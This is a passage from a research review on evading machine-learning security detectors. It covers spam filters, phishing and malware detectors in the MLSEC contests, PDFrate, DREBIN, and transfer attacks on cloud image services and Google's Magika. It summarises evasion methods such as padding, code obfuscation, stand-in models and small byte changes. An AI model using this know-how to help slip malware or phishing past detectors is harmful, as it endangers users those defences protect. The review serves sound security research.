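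The experiment favored the defenders. The padded messages in both halves used the same word lists, so the experiment shows that a filter can learn a list it has already seen. No spammer queried the retrained filter to find a new list. All the padded spam in the retraining half was correctly labeled, but a real filter would have to get those labels from its users. Lowd and Meek also weighted the new examples using the setting that gave the best test results. They write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can learn faster than spammers can find new words.

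The experiments tested retraining only against words that the spammer had found by querying, not words guessed from news or Usenet, although Graham-Cumming later wrote that they had shown it to work against all the attack types. The result for random dictionary words suggests that guessed words also lose their effect over time, since spammers had used such words until they counted as evidence of spam. A spammer without feedback wouldn't notice when this happened.

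### Seven phishing detectors and a leaderboard

Later evidence comes from the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, an annual contest in which security professionals, researchers and hobbyists attack detectors built for it. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), from the security company CUJO AI, describes the phishing contest that the company ran over six weeks that year. Contestants received ten artificial phishing pages and had to alter the code so that seven detectors accepted them, without changing how the pages looked.

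The contestants knew much more than the spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiment. Each query returned a score between 0 and 1, and the rules gave the threshold of 0.1. A page earned one point for each detector that scored it below the threshold, for a maximum of 70 points across all pages. Ties went to the team with fewer queries. The seven detectors were also versions of a single design, each limiting the influence of more features than the last, so contestants could learn something from which versions a page got past.

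Four of the nine contestants on the final leaderboard scored all 70 points. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the submission dates from the organisers.

| Team | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky (two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second place | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Ryan Reeves (alone) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth place | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

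Submitting all ten pages to all seven detectors took 70 queries, so the winners used at most 250 others to work out what to submit. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 for a perfect score, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked, but they presumably had less reason to limit their queries. The contestant in last place made 110,222 queries and scored three points, so feedback is of little use to someone without a good idea to test.

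CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that most contestants needed five to eight queries for each successful evasion. But the company's leaderboard shows a range from fewer than four to nearly 37,000, with only five of the nine contestants below ten.

Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to argue that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Reeves finished within 12 days on his own, whereas the two winners took until day 42. Apruzzese and colleagues count this as eight times as much time, but two people for 42 days is seven times one person for 12. These are also calendar days, not working hours. As they acknowledge in the appendix, the winners waited to see how others did, and the organisers recorded only when teams submitted pages, not when they made other queries.

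The winners' account doesn't settle the question, because it conflicts with the log. They say that when they entered, the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries. The leader reached that score on day 41, but the log shows the winners' first submission on day 31. Nobody knows how the fourth team worked either, although Apruzzese and colleagues reasonably assume that it automated most of its queries. The contest shows that teams can reach the same result with very different numbers of queries, but not how many hours of expert work replace a thousand queries.

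The public leaderboard also gave teams feedback. From day 12 everyone knew that a perfect score was possible with 608 queries, so a team that was stuck had reason to keep trying. A real phisher may not know whether any version of a page would get through.

The 2022 contest had eight detectors. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) report in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* that they came third with 46 of 80 possible points. Even with scores and a known threshold, a strong team could fail against more than 40% of its targets.

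### How the winners used the scores

The winning team described its work in Kaspersky's *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won*. It first considered training a copy of the detectors, but this would have taken too many queries, so it relied on "domain expertise and pure chance", guided by the scores.

The team started by submitting harmless pages, including some from Wikipedia. Three detectors gave these pages low scores, but the other four scored them well above 0.1. A real product with such a strict threshold would block many legitimate websites, so in this respect the contest was harder than attacking a usable product.

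The team first hid a lot of encyclopedia text in each phishing page, much as spammers add innocent words. This got past only the three lenient detectors. The team then used its knowledge of real phishing sites to disguise the page's code. One version still set off the last three detectors, and a small addition meant to make the page look more normal gave worse results on the first three. Another kind of disguise got past four detectors.

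The team tested whether the detectors were reacting to the script that unpacked the disguised page by submitting a page containing only that script. The scores were low enough to rule that out. The team then guessed that the detectors were measuring how often different characters occurred, and mixed the disguised code with ordinary prose. Nine of the ten pages now got past all seven detectors, but the three strictest gave scores of 0.084 to 0.087, just under the limit. The tenth page was too large and needed further changes.

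Each of these ideas was an educated guess, and several were wrong. The team learned from the scores which to drop and which nearly worked. Without the scores, the team would presumably have sent out pages with hidden encyclopedia text and failed against four of the seven detectors.

Reeves depended on feedback in a different way. He went through a list of popular websites until he found a page that all seven detectors accepted, then combined it with the phishing pages step by step. His expertise was in combining the two without changing what appeared on screen. He didn't need a theory of why the detectors accepted that page, because he could test each change on them.

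### Old tricks against malware detectors

In the 2020 competition, entrants could submit malware detectors and then attack everyone's. The attackers had to alter 50 malicious files so that three detectors accepted them, without changing what the files did when run. Apruzzese and colleagues cite the result as evidence that attackers can get past some systems without sophisticated techniques.

The winners, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020), used simple, well-known methods in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*. They had beaten all three detectors in the 2019 contest, so they began by repeating the first of that year's methods, adding harmless text and random data to each file. It earned 44 of 150 points. The files beat one detector 36 times out of 50, another 8 times and the third not at all.

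They then hid each malicious file inside a new program, a method that had also worked in 2019, and this fully defeated the first detector. To evade the second, they made the outer program resemble the Windows calculator. The third had already missed 21 of the files, and the programs differed mainly in the file hidden inside, so they inferred that the detector was recognising part of that file. They disguised it with a simple encoding, which brought them to a perfect score after 741 queries.

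The winners also knew more than an outsider would. The organisers had given everyone the first detector, and the winners had entered the second themselves. In CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), the organiser joked that people who enter a detector have a better chance in the attack. He had also recommended one of the winning tricks in presentations. Only the third detector was new to the team, and its opening guess failed completely against that detector.

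Ceschin and colleagues made 741 queries for 50 files, or about 15 per file. They report fewer than five per sample because they divided the total by 150, the number of successful evasions. They suggest that so few queries might escape the notice of a real security system.

Quiring, Pirch and colleagues describe the third detector, which they built, in *Against All Odds* (2020). Attackers' files got past it 23% of the time, compared with 58% and 94% for the other two. Only one of the five attackers beat it with all 50 files. Quiring and colleagues describe the attacks as "expert-driven" and say that the detectors returned only a verdict. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the detectors returned a probability. If Quiring and colleagues are right, the winners had much less information than the phishing contestants did a year later.

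Retraining was less successful here than with the spam filters. When Ceschin and colleagues added 594 evasive files from 2019 to their detector's training data, it caught all of their new evasive files but also flagged 78.54% of ordinary Windows programs, up from 0.1%. The evasive files looked so much like harmless software that the detector could no longer tell the two apart. A spam filter can give less weight to a word that spammers overuse without much harm to legitimate mail, but a malware detector can't flag every file that resembles the calculator.

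In the 2021 malware contest, the best team achieved 196 of 300 possible evasions with 600 queries, and the top detectors let through fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions. But these detectors may not have been usable in practice. Kaspersky's malware team found that the winning detector flagged most of the clean programs they tried.

The same team's files would have earned about 180 points for evading detectors, but many of them no longer behaved correctly in the contest's test environment, and the team came sixth. An attacker doesn't need access to the target to check whether a program still works, but checking takes time and skill that a count of queries leaves out.

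### Did the contestants guess?

Apruzzese and colleagues call guessing "a crucial part of a real attack" in a published reply to their paper's reviewers, where they discuss the phishing contest. They suggest that one contestant may have made a lucky initial guess and built the rest of the attack on it. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author, had helped to organise the 2020 competition.

The winners' accounts support the narrower claim that expertise reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Contestants had to guess which ideas to try, and experts guessed well enough to need only a few hundred queries. But neither winning team's first guess was good enough, and both teams used the detectors' answers to correct their guesses. The competitions can't show that an attack would succeed without queries, because every contestant could test as much as they liked, with no penalty except in the rankings.

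The contestants' early attempts come closest to showing what expertise can do by itself. When Ceschin and colleagues repeated their old method, it succeeded in 29% of cases, and every success was against one of the two detectors they already knew. Kaspersky's hidden text got past three of seven phishing detectors, after a few queries with harmless pages. A contestant needs every page to get past every detector, but such results might satisfy a criminal, who can profit from sending a million messages even if filters stop most of them.

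CUJO AI also ran a small test on products that the 2020 contestants had not been trying to beat. It uploaded ten of the original malware files to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and on average 79% of the engines detected them. The average was 62% for the winners' versions of the same files, 65% for the originals with junk data added, and 53% for the originals packed into an ordinary self-extracting archive. The archive required no queries, yet it worked better against these engines than changes the winners had refined by testing them on other detectors. However, engines on VirusTotal don't always behave like the full products that customers install.

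## Which gap in knowledge costs the attacker most: features, training data or algorithm?

Lowd and Meek's spammer and the competition teams could correct a bad guess because they could see the filter's decisions. An attacker who can't see a detector's decisions can practise on a copy of it, but the copy may have the wrong features, training data or learning algorithm.

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov measured how much some of these gaps in knowledge hinder an attacker of PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDFs.

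### A detector with published features

PDFrate used a random forest, an algorithm that trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their votes. It had 1,000 trees, and a file's score was the percentage of them that voted "malicious". The trees used 202 features, such as the number of fonts, the length of the author's name and the size of the file. PDFrate's developers described 135 of these in a technical report but never disclosed the other 67. Šrndić and Laskov found a way to alter 68 of the known features by adding text that PDFrate would count but a PDF reader would skip, which kept the file working. They could set 35 of these features freely but could only increase the other 33.

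They started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have been especially hard to disguise. All but three scored 100%.

In one of their two attacks, mimicry, they gave a malicious file as many of a harmless file's feature values as they could. They did this with 30 different harmless files, scored the results on a local copy of the detector and submitted only the best one to PDFrate. Mimicry requires no knowledge of how the detector weighs its features, but a better copy helps to pick the best of the 30.

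The other attack was gradient-based. A random forest's score changes in jumps and has no usable gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov trained a support vector machine (SVM) as a stand-in. They changed each file's features in the direction that lowered the SVM's score, while keeping their values close to those in real harmless files.

Attackers who lacked PDFrate's training data used a substitute collection of the same size, with malicious files from VirusTotal and harmless ones from Google searches.

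| What the attacker knows besides the features | Attack | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mimicry | 42% |
| Nothing | Gradient-based | 34% |
| Algorithm | Mimicry | 37% |
| Training data | Gradient-based | 29% |
| Training data and algorithm | Mimicry | 28% |

Knowing the training data helped attackers somewhat more than knowing the algorithm. For mimicry, learning the algorithm lowered the median from 42% to 37%, and adding the data lowered it to 28%, a total improvement of 14 percentage points. But an attacker who knew neither the data nor the algorithm and used the gradient-based attack came within 6 points of the best result.

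### What the PDFrate attackers already had

Šrndić and Laskov concluded that knowledge of the features contributed most to the attacks' success. Their experiment can't establish this, because every attacker in it knew the features. They left out attackers who didn't, since they knew of no technique such an attacker could use. They also chose the detector PDFrate partly because its features were documented, and noted that better-known detectors used features that were secret or much harder to control.

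The experiment does show that keeping a third of the features secret may not protect a detector. The features of a PDF file depend on each other. For example, adding text makes the file larger, which changes the relative position of everything in it. The attacks may therefore have altered some of the 67 secret features by accident. A copy built from the 135 known features also gave scores similar to the real service's, so the secret features may have added little information to the known ones.

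The PDFrate service displayed some of the information it extracted from each file, and Šrndić and Laskov used this output to check that their own code measured the features in the same way. They prepared the attack files offline, but an attacker with no access to the service would have had to trust the technical report.

PDFrate's developers published no threshold, so nobody can say how many of the files "evaded" it. At a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed in every case except mimicry by the attacker who knew only the features. At 35%, the extra knowledge would look much more important, because PDFrate would have stopped at least half of the mimicry files made with substitute data but passed at least half of those made with the real data and algorithm. At 10%, the limit in the 2021 phishing contest, it would have stopped at least half of the files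 from every attack, but probably many harmless documents too. Šrndić and Laskov partly made up for the missing threshold by testing the whole range of thresholds on 1,051 harmless files. The attacks sharply reduced detection wherever the threshold kept false alarms below 0.5%.

### Trusting a poor copy

An attacker without the right training data also misjudges how well the attack is working. When Šrndić and Laskov used the correct algorithm with substitute data, the mimicry files had a median score of 18% on their local copy but 37% on PDFrate. With the real training data, the medians were 29% and 28%.

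The SVM was even more misleading. It was 99.5% accurate when trained and tested on the substitute files, but only 61% accurate on PDFrate's files, where random guessing would have achieved 50%. The attacker could calculate only the first figure. The SVM also classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before anyone had altered them.

A missing feature can have the same effect. Suppose a sender knows everything about the toy spam filter except that it checks how recently a linked website was registered. The sender's copy would give the original email 1.5 for "free" and 1.0 for the unfamiliar sender, a total of 2.5. That is below the threshold of 3, so the sender would see no need to change it, but the real filter would score the email 5.0 and block it.

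### Removing one kind of knowledge at a time

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed a way to vary these gaps separately. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three are the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm they use for their copy of the model and the training examples they have, while leverage is the set of features they can change. An attacker may know about a feature but be unable to change it, as when a spammer's email exists to advertise a new website.

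Suciu and colleagues tested evasion on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Their gradient-based attack altered the pixels that most influenced the answer, and they ran it 100 times in each of 11 settings.

| What the attacker has | Success on own copy | Success on target |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and control | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of pixels hidden | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of pixels hidden | 86% | 7% |
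| Network with one layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Network with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| 80% of the training images and 5,000 others | 90% | 18% |
| 80% of the training images and 10,000 others | 96% | 19% |
| Control over 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
| Control over 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Control over 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

Any gap in knowledge cut the success rate from 80% to 20% or less, even though at least two-thirds of the attacks worked on the attackers' own copies. The copy was most misleading for the attacker with the shallower network, who had 99 apparent successes and 10 real ones. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar problem with malware, where attacks that were stronger against the attacker's own model did not reliably transfer better and sometimes transferred worse.

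Suciu and colleagues concluded that secret features reduced the success rate most, but their results support this only weakly. With 100 attacks per setting, the difference between 7 successes with hidden pixels and 10 with a shallower network could easily be chance. Hiding more pixels also hurt the attacker less than hiding fewer, the opposite of what we would expect if missing features caused the failures.

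This may be because the researchers hid the pixels by cropping a frame from the edge of each image, and in this standard collection of digits the outermost pixels are nearly always blank. The attacker who lost 32% of the pixels therefore lost very little information about the digits. Much of the fall to 3% may come from having to train a separate network. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a real attacker might lack some of an image classifier's features when, for example, attacking a self-driving car whose camera angle is unknown.

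### Guessing the features of an Android detector

Abaid, Kaafar and Jha, in *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, tested the attacker that the PDFrate study had left out. They attacked DREBIN, a 2014 detector of malicious Android apps. It has about 545,000 features, including the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. Each feature is present or absent, and a linear SVM adds up the weights of those present, much as the toy filter does.

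DREBIN was not publicly available, so Abaid and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Their version caught 92% of malware, close to the original's 94%. They then tested eight attackers on 1,010 malicious apps that it had detected, one attacker for each combination of knowing or not knowing the training data, the features and the algorithm.

An attacker who didn't know the features guessed them from earlier research on Android malware, which had relied on permissions and system calls, and built a copy that used only those. Each attacker then removed an app's most suspicious features, according to their own copy, and added the most innocent ones.

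Every attacker who knew either the training data or the features could reduce the detection rate from 100% to 0%. Those who knew neither could reduce it to 12%, and knowing the algorithm made little difference to them.

The attackers did worse when they could only remove features. In that case, an attacker who had the training data but had to guess the features could reduce detection only to 55%, while an attacker who knew the features but used substitute data reduced it to below 30%. In this comparison, the most direct in any of the three studies, not knowing the features hindered the attacker more than not having the training data. The difference disappeared when the attackers could also add innocent features, just as extra padding made up for a poor choice of words against the spam filters.

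The blind attacker's 12% is probably too optimistic, because Abaid and colleagues gave this attacker several kinds of help:

- DREBIN really does use permissions and system calls. The researchers point out that it uses so many features that they couldn't find a plausible set without any overlap.
- The malware in the substitute data came from DREBIN's own collection, although they had removed those apps from the training data of their version.
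- They chose logistic regression for the copy because, of the algorithms they tried on DREBIN's data, its accuracy came closest to DREBIN's. A blind attacker couldn't make this comparison.
- The 12% is the lowest detection rate the attacker reached. In some attacks, detection rose again as the attacker changed more features, and an attacker without feedback wouldn't know when to stop.

Abaid and colleagues also edited lists of features rather than the apps themselves, except for one real piece of malware, which they got past their version of DREBIN by disguising 15 features. This difference can affect whether an attack works. PDFrate's developers had described an attack that worked well when they changed the feature values directly, but it mostly failed when Šrndić and Laskov tried to build real files with those values, because each change disturbed other features.

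The result also depended on the detector's algorithm. When Abaid and colleagues replaced DREBIN's SVM with a random forest, attackers who had to guess the features had almost no success, and the blind attacker never got detection below 78%. PDFrate was also a random forest and did badly against attackers who knew its features, so the algorithm alone doesn't explain the resistance. But Abaid and colleagues' random forest may have been a poor detector. In a preliminary test it found only 4% of the malware in DREBIN's data, and 50% when the researchers trained it on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps.

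When a neural network replaced DREBIN, a blind attacker could reduce detection to 23%. That attacker did better than one who knew the features but had substitute data, so extra knowledge didn't always help. Abaid and colleagues call this unpredictable and suggest that a real attacker might have to try several sets of features, and would need feedback to see which works.

### Large changes, small changes and hidden features

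None of the three studies found that knowing the algorithm helped the attacker more than knowing the features. Their results differ on how much the other gaps matter. Substitute data and the wrong algorithm made only a modest difference to attacks on PDFrate and hardly any to attacks on DREBIN's SVM, but most of the attacks on the digit reader failed when the network was slightly different.

One likely reason is the size of the changes. The PDFrate attacks altered dozens of features at once, and the gradient-based version pushed files far past the SVM's threshold. Such an attack can still work if the attacker's copy of the model puts the threshold in slightly the wrong place. An attack that makes only a few precise changes has much less room for error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, an attacker who changed ten bytes of a file succeeded 90% of the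 time with the exact model, but 35% of the time with a version retrained from a different random starting point. The two models used the same features and differed only in their learned parameters.

However, larger changes don't make up for every gap in knowledge. In the digit experiment, attackers who had pixels hidden from them changed the images two to three times as much as the fully informed attacker, yet succeeded less often than attackers with the wrong network or incomplete training data.

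How much a gap in knowledge hinders the attacker also depends on the kind of data. Suciu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on poisoning rather than evasion. In poisoning, the attacker slips misleading examples into the training data so that the finished model misjudges one chosen item. They attacked a photo classifier and a version of DREBIN. Against the photo classifier, the attack worked about 70% of the time with full knowledge, and between 62% and 71% of the time whichever kind of knowledge they took away. Against DREBIN, it worked 50% of the time with full knowledge. That fell to between 33% and 35% when the attacker used a different algorithm or settings, and to between 21% and 29% when the attacker had only a small part of the training data or used other data. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time.

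Neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to carry similar information, but an Android app has hundreds of thousands of separate features. A copy of the model that lacks some of them may give the attacker no hint of what they contribute. Suciu and colleagues add that commercial malware detectors often combine features that anyone could guess with undisclosed ones, such as a program's reputation. Reputation depends on more than the contents of the file, so guessing that a detector uses it doesn't tell the attacker how to improve the program's reputation.

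*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2020 survey, calls knowledge of the defender's features critical to attacks that rely on transfer. That fits the DREBIN results, but the PDFrate attackers managed without knowing a third of the features. The effect of hidden features seems to depend on whether they carry information that the known ones don't, and whether the attacker's changes happen to affect them. Both vary from system to system, so it is hard to say in general how far a company could rely on keeping its features secret.

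### Recent tests on malware and network traffic

Comparisons between well-informed and poorly informed attackers are often less clear than they look. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports that an attacker with full knowledge of a Windows malware detector succeeded 100% of the time, while one who knew only the type of features and could query the detector for scores succeeded 13% of the time. But the fully informed attacker changed the feature values directly, while the other had to modify working programs. Some of the gap, perhaps most of it, comes from this difference in method rather than the difference in knowledge.

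Attackers may have little to base a guess on when the target analyses network traffic. *PLAA* (2026) argues that outsiders can rarely obtain the software that extracts a network detector's features, so it assumes an attacker who knows nothing about them. *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) varied what attackers could see as they disguised port scans, which are probes for open services on a network. The attackers were programs trained against one detector, and some were then tested against another.

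Three programs trained against a decision-tree detector, each with different information about the detector's features, were then tested against a neural network. The program with the least information and the one given the 20 most important features each evaded detection 99.8% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the one given full information. In the other direction, a program with full information that had trained against the neural network evaded the decision trees 65.0% of the time. Another, which had trained against a different neural network and was given 20 features, evaded them 0.4% of the time. The study tested only one trained program in each case and did not isolate the cause of the differences, so the results are weak evidence of how much access to the features helps an attacker. The 20 features also differed between detectors, so the last program may have failed because it was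 given different features from those it had trained on.

In *REPLICANT*, the largest recent comparison, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to disguise malicious Android apps by adding code from harmless ones. The program was trained on a stand-in model and then attacked a target that could differ in its algorithm, features or year of training data. They used seven algorithms, three feature sets and two training years, and tested all 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target. In one version of the attack, the program prepared each app on the stand-in and submitted it to the target without any feedback. In the other, it could query the target up to 20 times per app, and each query revealed only whether the target flagged the app.

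| How the stand-in differs from the target | Success without queries | Success with up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Different training apps from the same year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Different training year | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Different algorithm | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Different features | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| Different year, algorithm and features | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Without queries, the attacker lost about 17 percentage points from having the wrong features and about 15 from having the wrong algorithm, a difference too small to show which matters more. Getting all three wrong was hardly worse than getting one wrong. With queries, the attacker lost about 18 points from having the wrong features and only 9 from having the wrong algorithm.

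McFadden and colleagues explain why feedback helps the attacker more when the target uses a different algorithm than when it uses different features. A different algorithm puts the line between harmless and malicious somewhere else, and the attacker can keep adding harmless code until the app crosses it. If the features are different, some of the added code doesn't affect the app's score, however much the attacker adds.

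These figures probably understate how much an attack suffers when the attacker has no idea what the features are, because the three feature sets overlap. The smallest is a subset of DREBIN's, and the other shares many features with DREBIN's. The figures are also averages, and success varied widely between targets. Against the hardest detector, when the features, training data and algorithm all differed, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time without queries and 41.1% with them.

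In this study, lacking feedback lowered the attacker's success rate more than any other gap. Even when the attacker had the right algorithm and features, going without queries lowered the rate by 37 points. McFadden and colleagues also tested an attacker that chose at random which harmless code to add and when to submit the app. With up to 20 yes-or-no answers, this random attacker succeeded 59.4% of the time across all the combinations, compared with 43.3% for the trained program without any answers.

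## Does an attack built on a stand-in model work on the real one?

In McFadden and colleagues' experiment, attacks prepared on a stand-in often worked without any feedback. But the researchers had built both the stand-ins and the targets, and a commercial product contains much more than a model.

### Why two models make the same mistakes

Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up the same patterns. Most spam filters will learn that "free" is suspicious, whichever messages they train on, so removing the word should lower a message's spam score in all of them.

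*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* puts this into mathematical form. It uses the loss, a number that grows as a model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker wants to raise the target's loss but can calculate only the stand-in's gradient, so they change the input in the direction that works best on the stand-in. If the change has size ε, the target's loss rises by approximately

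ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker with the real model has an angle of zero and a cosine of 1, which is the best possible result. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and the attack achieves nothing.

The same formula gives the change in the toy spam filter's score, if we pretend that its features can take any value. Its four weights (+1.5, +2.5, +1.0 and −0.5) form a gradient with a length of about 3.12. A sender who knows the weights and makes a change of size 1 can lower the email's score from 5.0 to 1.88, below the threshold of 3. If the sender's stand-in swaps the weights of "free" and the new website, the cosine is 0.90, and the email scores 2.20 and still gets through. If the stand-in lacks the website feature, the cosine is 0.60, the email scores 3.13 and the filter blocks it.

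The length of the target's gradient doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. A longer gradient means the target reacts more strongly to small changes in its input, which makes it easier to fool from any stand-in. The stand-in's stability also matters, because a complicated model can have quirks that would disappear if it were trained on a different sample of the same data. An attack that exploits such a quirk is unlikely to work on other models.

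The researchers tested attacks built on stand-ins against models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each stand-in from 5,900 others. Attacks built on simpler stand-ins worked better on average, although they had to alter the images more. Stand-ins trained on only a fifth of the images did about as well. The researchers concluded that an attacker needs only a small amount of similar data, with almost no knowledge of the model and no queries to it.

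That conclusion holds for attackers who know the features, as all the attackers in the study did. The formula also assumes small changes. An attacker can't use it to choose a stand-in, because measuring the angle requires the target's gradient. The formula explains why models with similar gradients share weaknesses, but it doesn't predict how similar the gradients of an amateur's stand-in and a company's product will be.

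### What happens to an image before the model sees it

Services that label pictures usually compress and resize them first. Either step can wipe out an attacker's carefully calculated change. When a service shrinks a large photo, for example, altering some of the original pixels may have no effect on the result.

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, found that many published attacks alter the image after it has been resized and ignore the losses from JPEG compression. Altering the image after resizing assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size, and it leaves fewer pixels to search. Some attacks also use pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no real image file can contain. Wu and colleagues list several widely used attacks with such flaws, along with papers from 2024 and 2025.

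Most researchers test attacks on their own computers, partly because real services charge for queries and respond slowly. At about $1 per 1,000 queries, testing an attack on 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each would cost $1,000. A real service also takes between half a second and two seconds to respond, whereas a local model can process more than 100 queries a second. Researchers who test locally trust themselves not to use information that a real attacker wouldn't have.

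Wu and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 images, both the usual way and through a service that accepted only ordinary image files. Two of the attacks succeeded much less often through the service, and the third succeeded only about 5% of the time either way. All three used queries rather than stand-in models, and the researchers had built the "cloud" service themselves around three standard models. The results show how much preprocessing can matter, but they don't measure how well Google's or Amazon's products resist attack. The usual way of testing would presumably also overstate the success of attacks built on stand-in models.

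The attacker must also guess the system's preprocessing. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini point out in *Preprocessors Matter!* that an attack can be much more effective if the attacker knows how the system crops, resizes or compresses its inputs.

### Tests on commercial image services

Some published success rates against real services are high. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) reports rates above 90% against Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, with two queries per image. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack that combined 20 stand-ins changed Google's top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image.

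Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, got much lower figures from a larger test. They trained stand-ins on about 5,000 photos in ten classes and combined them with nine attack methods in 180 settings. They then sent 36,000 altered photos to four commercial services, having made all the changes in advance, without feedback. The table shows the average over the 162 settings that used one family of networks, next to an experiment with random noise.

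| Service | Calculated changes, average | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4% | 25.4% |

Much of the gap between these figures and the 91% probably comes from different definitions of success. These services return several labels per image. For a photo of a baseball, Amazon's returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). An attack that only swapped the first two would change the top label, but the service would still return "Baseball". Mao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if no correct label remained above a minimum confidence. Their averages also include every poor choice of stand-in and method, so the figures describe what an inexperienced attacker could expect. An attacker with 20 stand-ins and a few queries to guide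 the attack should do better by any measure.

However, the rates may include some photos that the services would have mislabelled anyway. The researchers also warn against ranking the services, because the order changed with the task. When they tried to make the services misidentify a person's gender, average success ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

The choice of attack method mattered more than the choice of stand-in. A crude method that takes one step along the gradient succeeded about 12 percentage points more often than a sophisticated one that searches for the smallest change that works, which leaves little room for error.

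Several reasonable guesses about stand-ins were wrong. Starting from a network already trained on a large public collection made the stand-in more accurate, but made its attacks slightly less likely to fool the services. Simpler stand-ins weren't reliably better, contrary to results with handwritten digits. In one family of networks, the version with 16 layers beat those with 11, 13 and 19 by about 8 points. Mao and colleagues conclude that training a good stand-in takes trial and error, which an attacker without feedback can't do.

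Mao and colleagues made the random noise by raising or lowering each pixel value by the same amount, choosing the direction at random. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per image, stopping when one fooled the stand-in. This method used no gradients, but on all four services it worked better than the calculated changes did on average. The noise also altered the images more overall than most of the calculated changes did, and the total size of a change was closely related to its success.

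An attacker may not need a stand-in model. Goodman and Wei (2019) report in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* that simple changes such as adding noise, rotating the image and removing colour fooled three commercial services about 100% of the time and Amazon's about 50% of the time. The advertisers on Chinese social media most often added noise without calculating it, and calculating it might not have helped them much.

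The services have probably replaced these models since. Newer defences could make transfer harder, but Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that researchers had mostly tested recent attacks of this kind against weak defences.

### When the company publishes the model

Attackers don't need a stand-in if they can download the real model. Google published Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, and also used it in Gmail. Gmail checks attachments for signs of known malware, then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. An attacker who makes Magika misidentify a malicious PDF may get it sent to a scanner that can't recognise malicious PDFs.

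In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers mostly from Google guessed that Gmail ran the published version of the model. With Gmail's permission, they sent several files through Gmail and saw that its model behaved like the public one. The two did have identical parameters, so the researchers could calculate gradients on the model they were attacking.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers made it misidentify 90% of files by changing five of those bytes, without trying to keep the files working. They had to change 13 bytes to get the same success rate on seven common file types while keeping the files working.

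These rates are for Magika alone. The researchers report only one demonstration against Gmail as a whole, using a malicious PDF they chose because popular antivirus programs didn't recognise it. Gmail seemed to send any file whose name ended in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output, so they removed the ending. They also had to mislead older tools for identifying file types. Gmail then delivered the file to another of their accounts. It opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the recipient might have to restore the ending first.

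The researchers had to guess very little about the model in this attack. They had to guess whether Gmail used the published version, but they found out with a few emails. They learned about the rules for file names in the same way. An attacker without permission could have done both, but Google might have noticed.

### Turning the published model back into a stand-in

Google could have kept publishing Magika while running a different version in Gmail. The attacker would again have a stand-in, though a very good one. The researchers tested several ways to make the two versions differ, assuming that the attacker knew the design and could collect similar training data.

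| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success against Magika |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, with files that need not work | 5 | 90% |
| The exact model, with files that must work | 13 | 90% |
| One copy retrained from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| 512 copies, against a version with a secret key | 50 | 20% |

Retraining alone was a weak defence. An attacker who trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once did almost as well as one with the exact model. Making the model read slightly different parts of each file was a better defence, but with enough copies (the researchers trained up to 4,096) the attacker's success rate rose above 90% again. An attacker could avoid some of this work by sending test files to find out which parts the model read.

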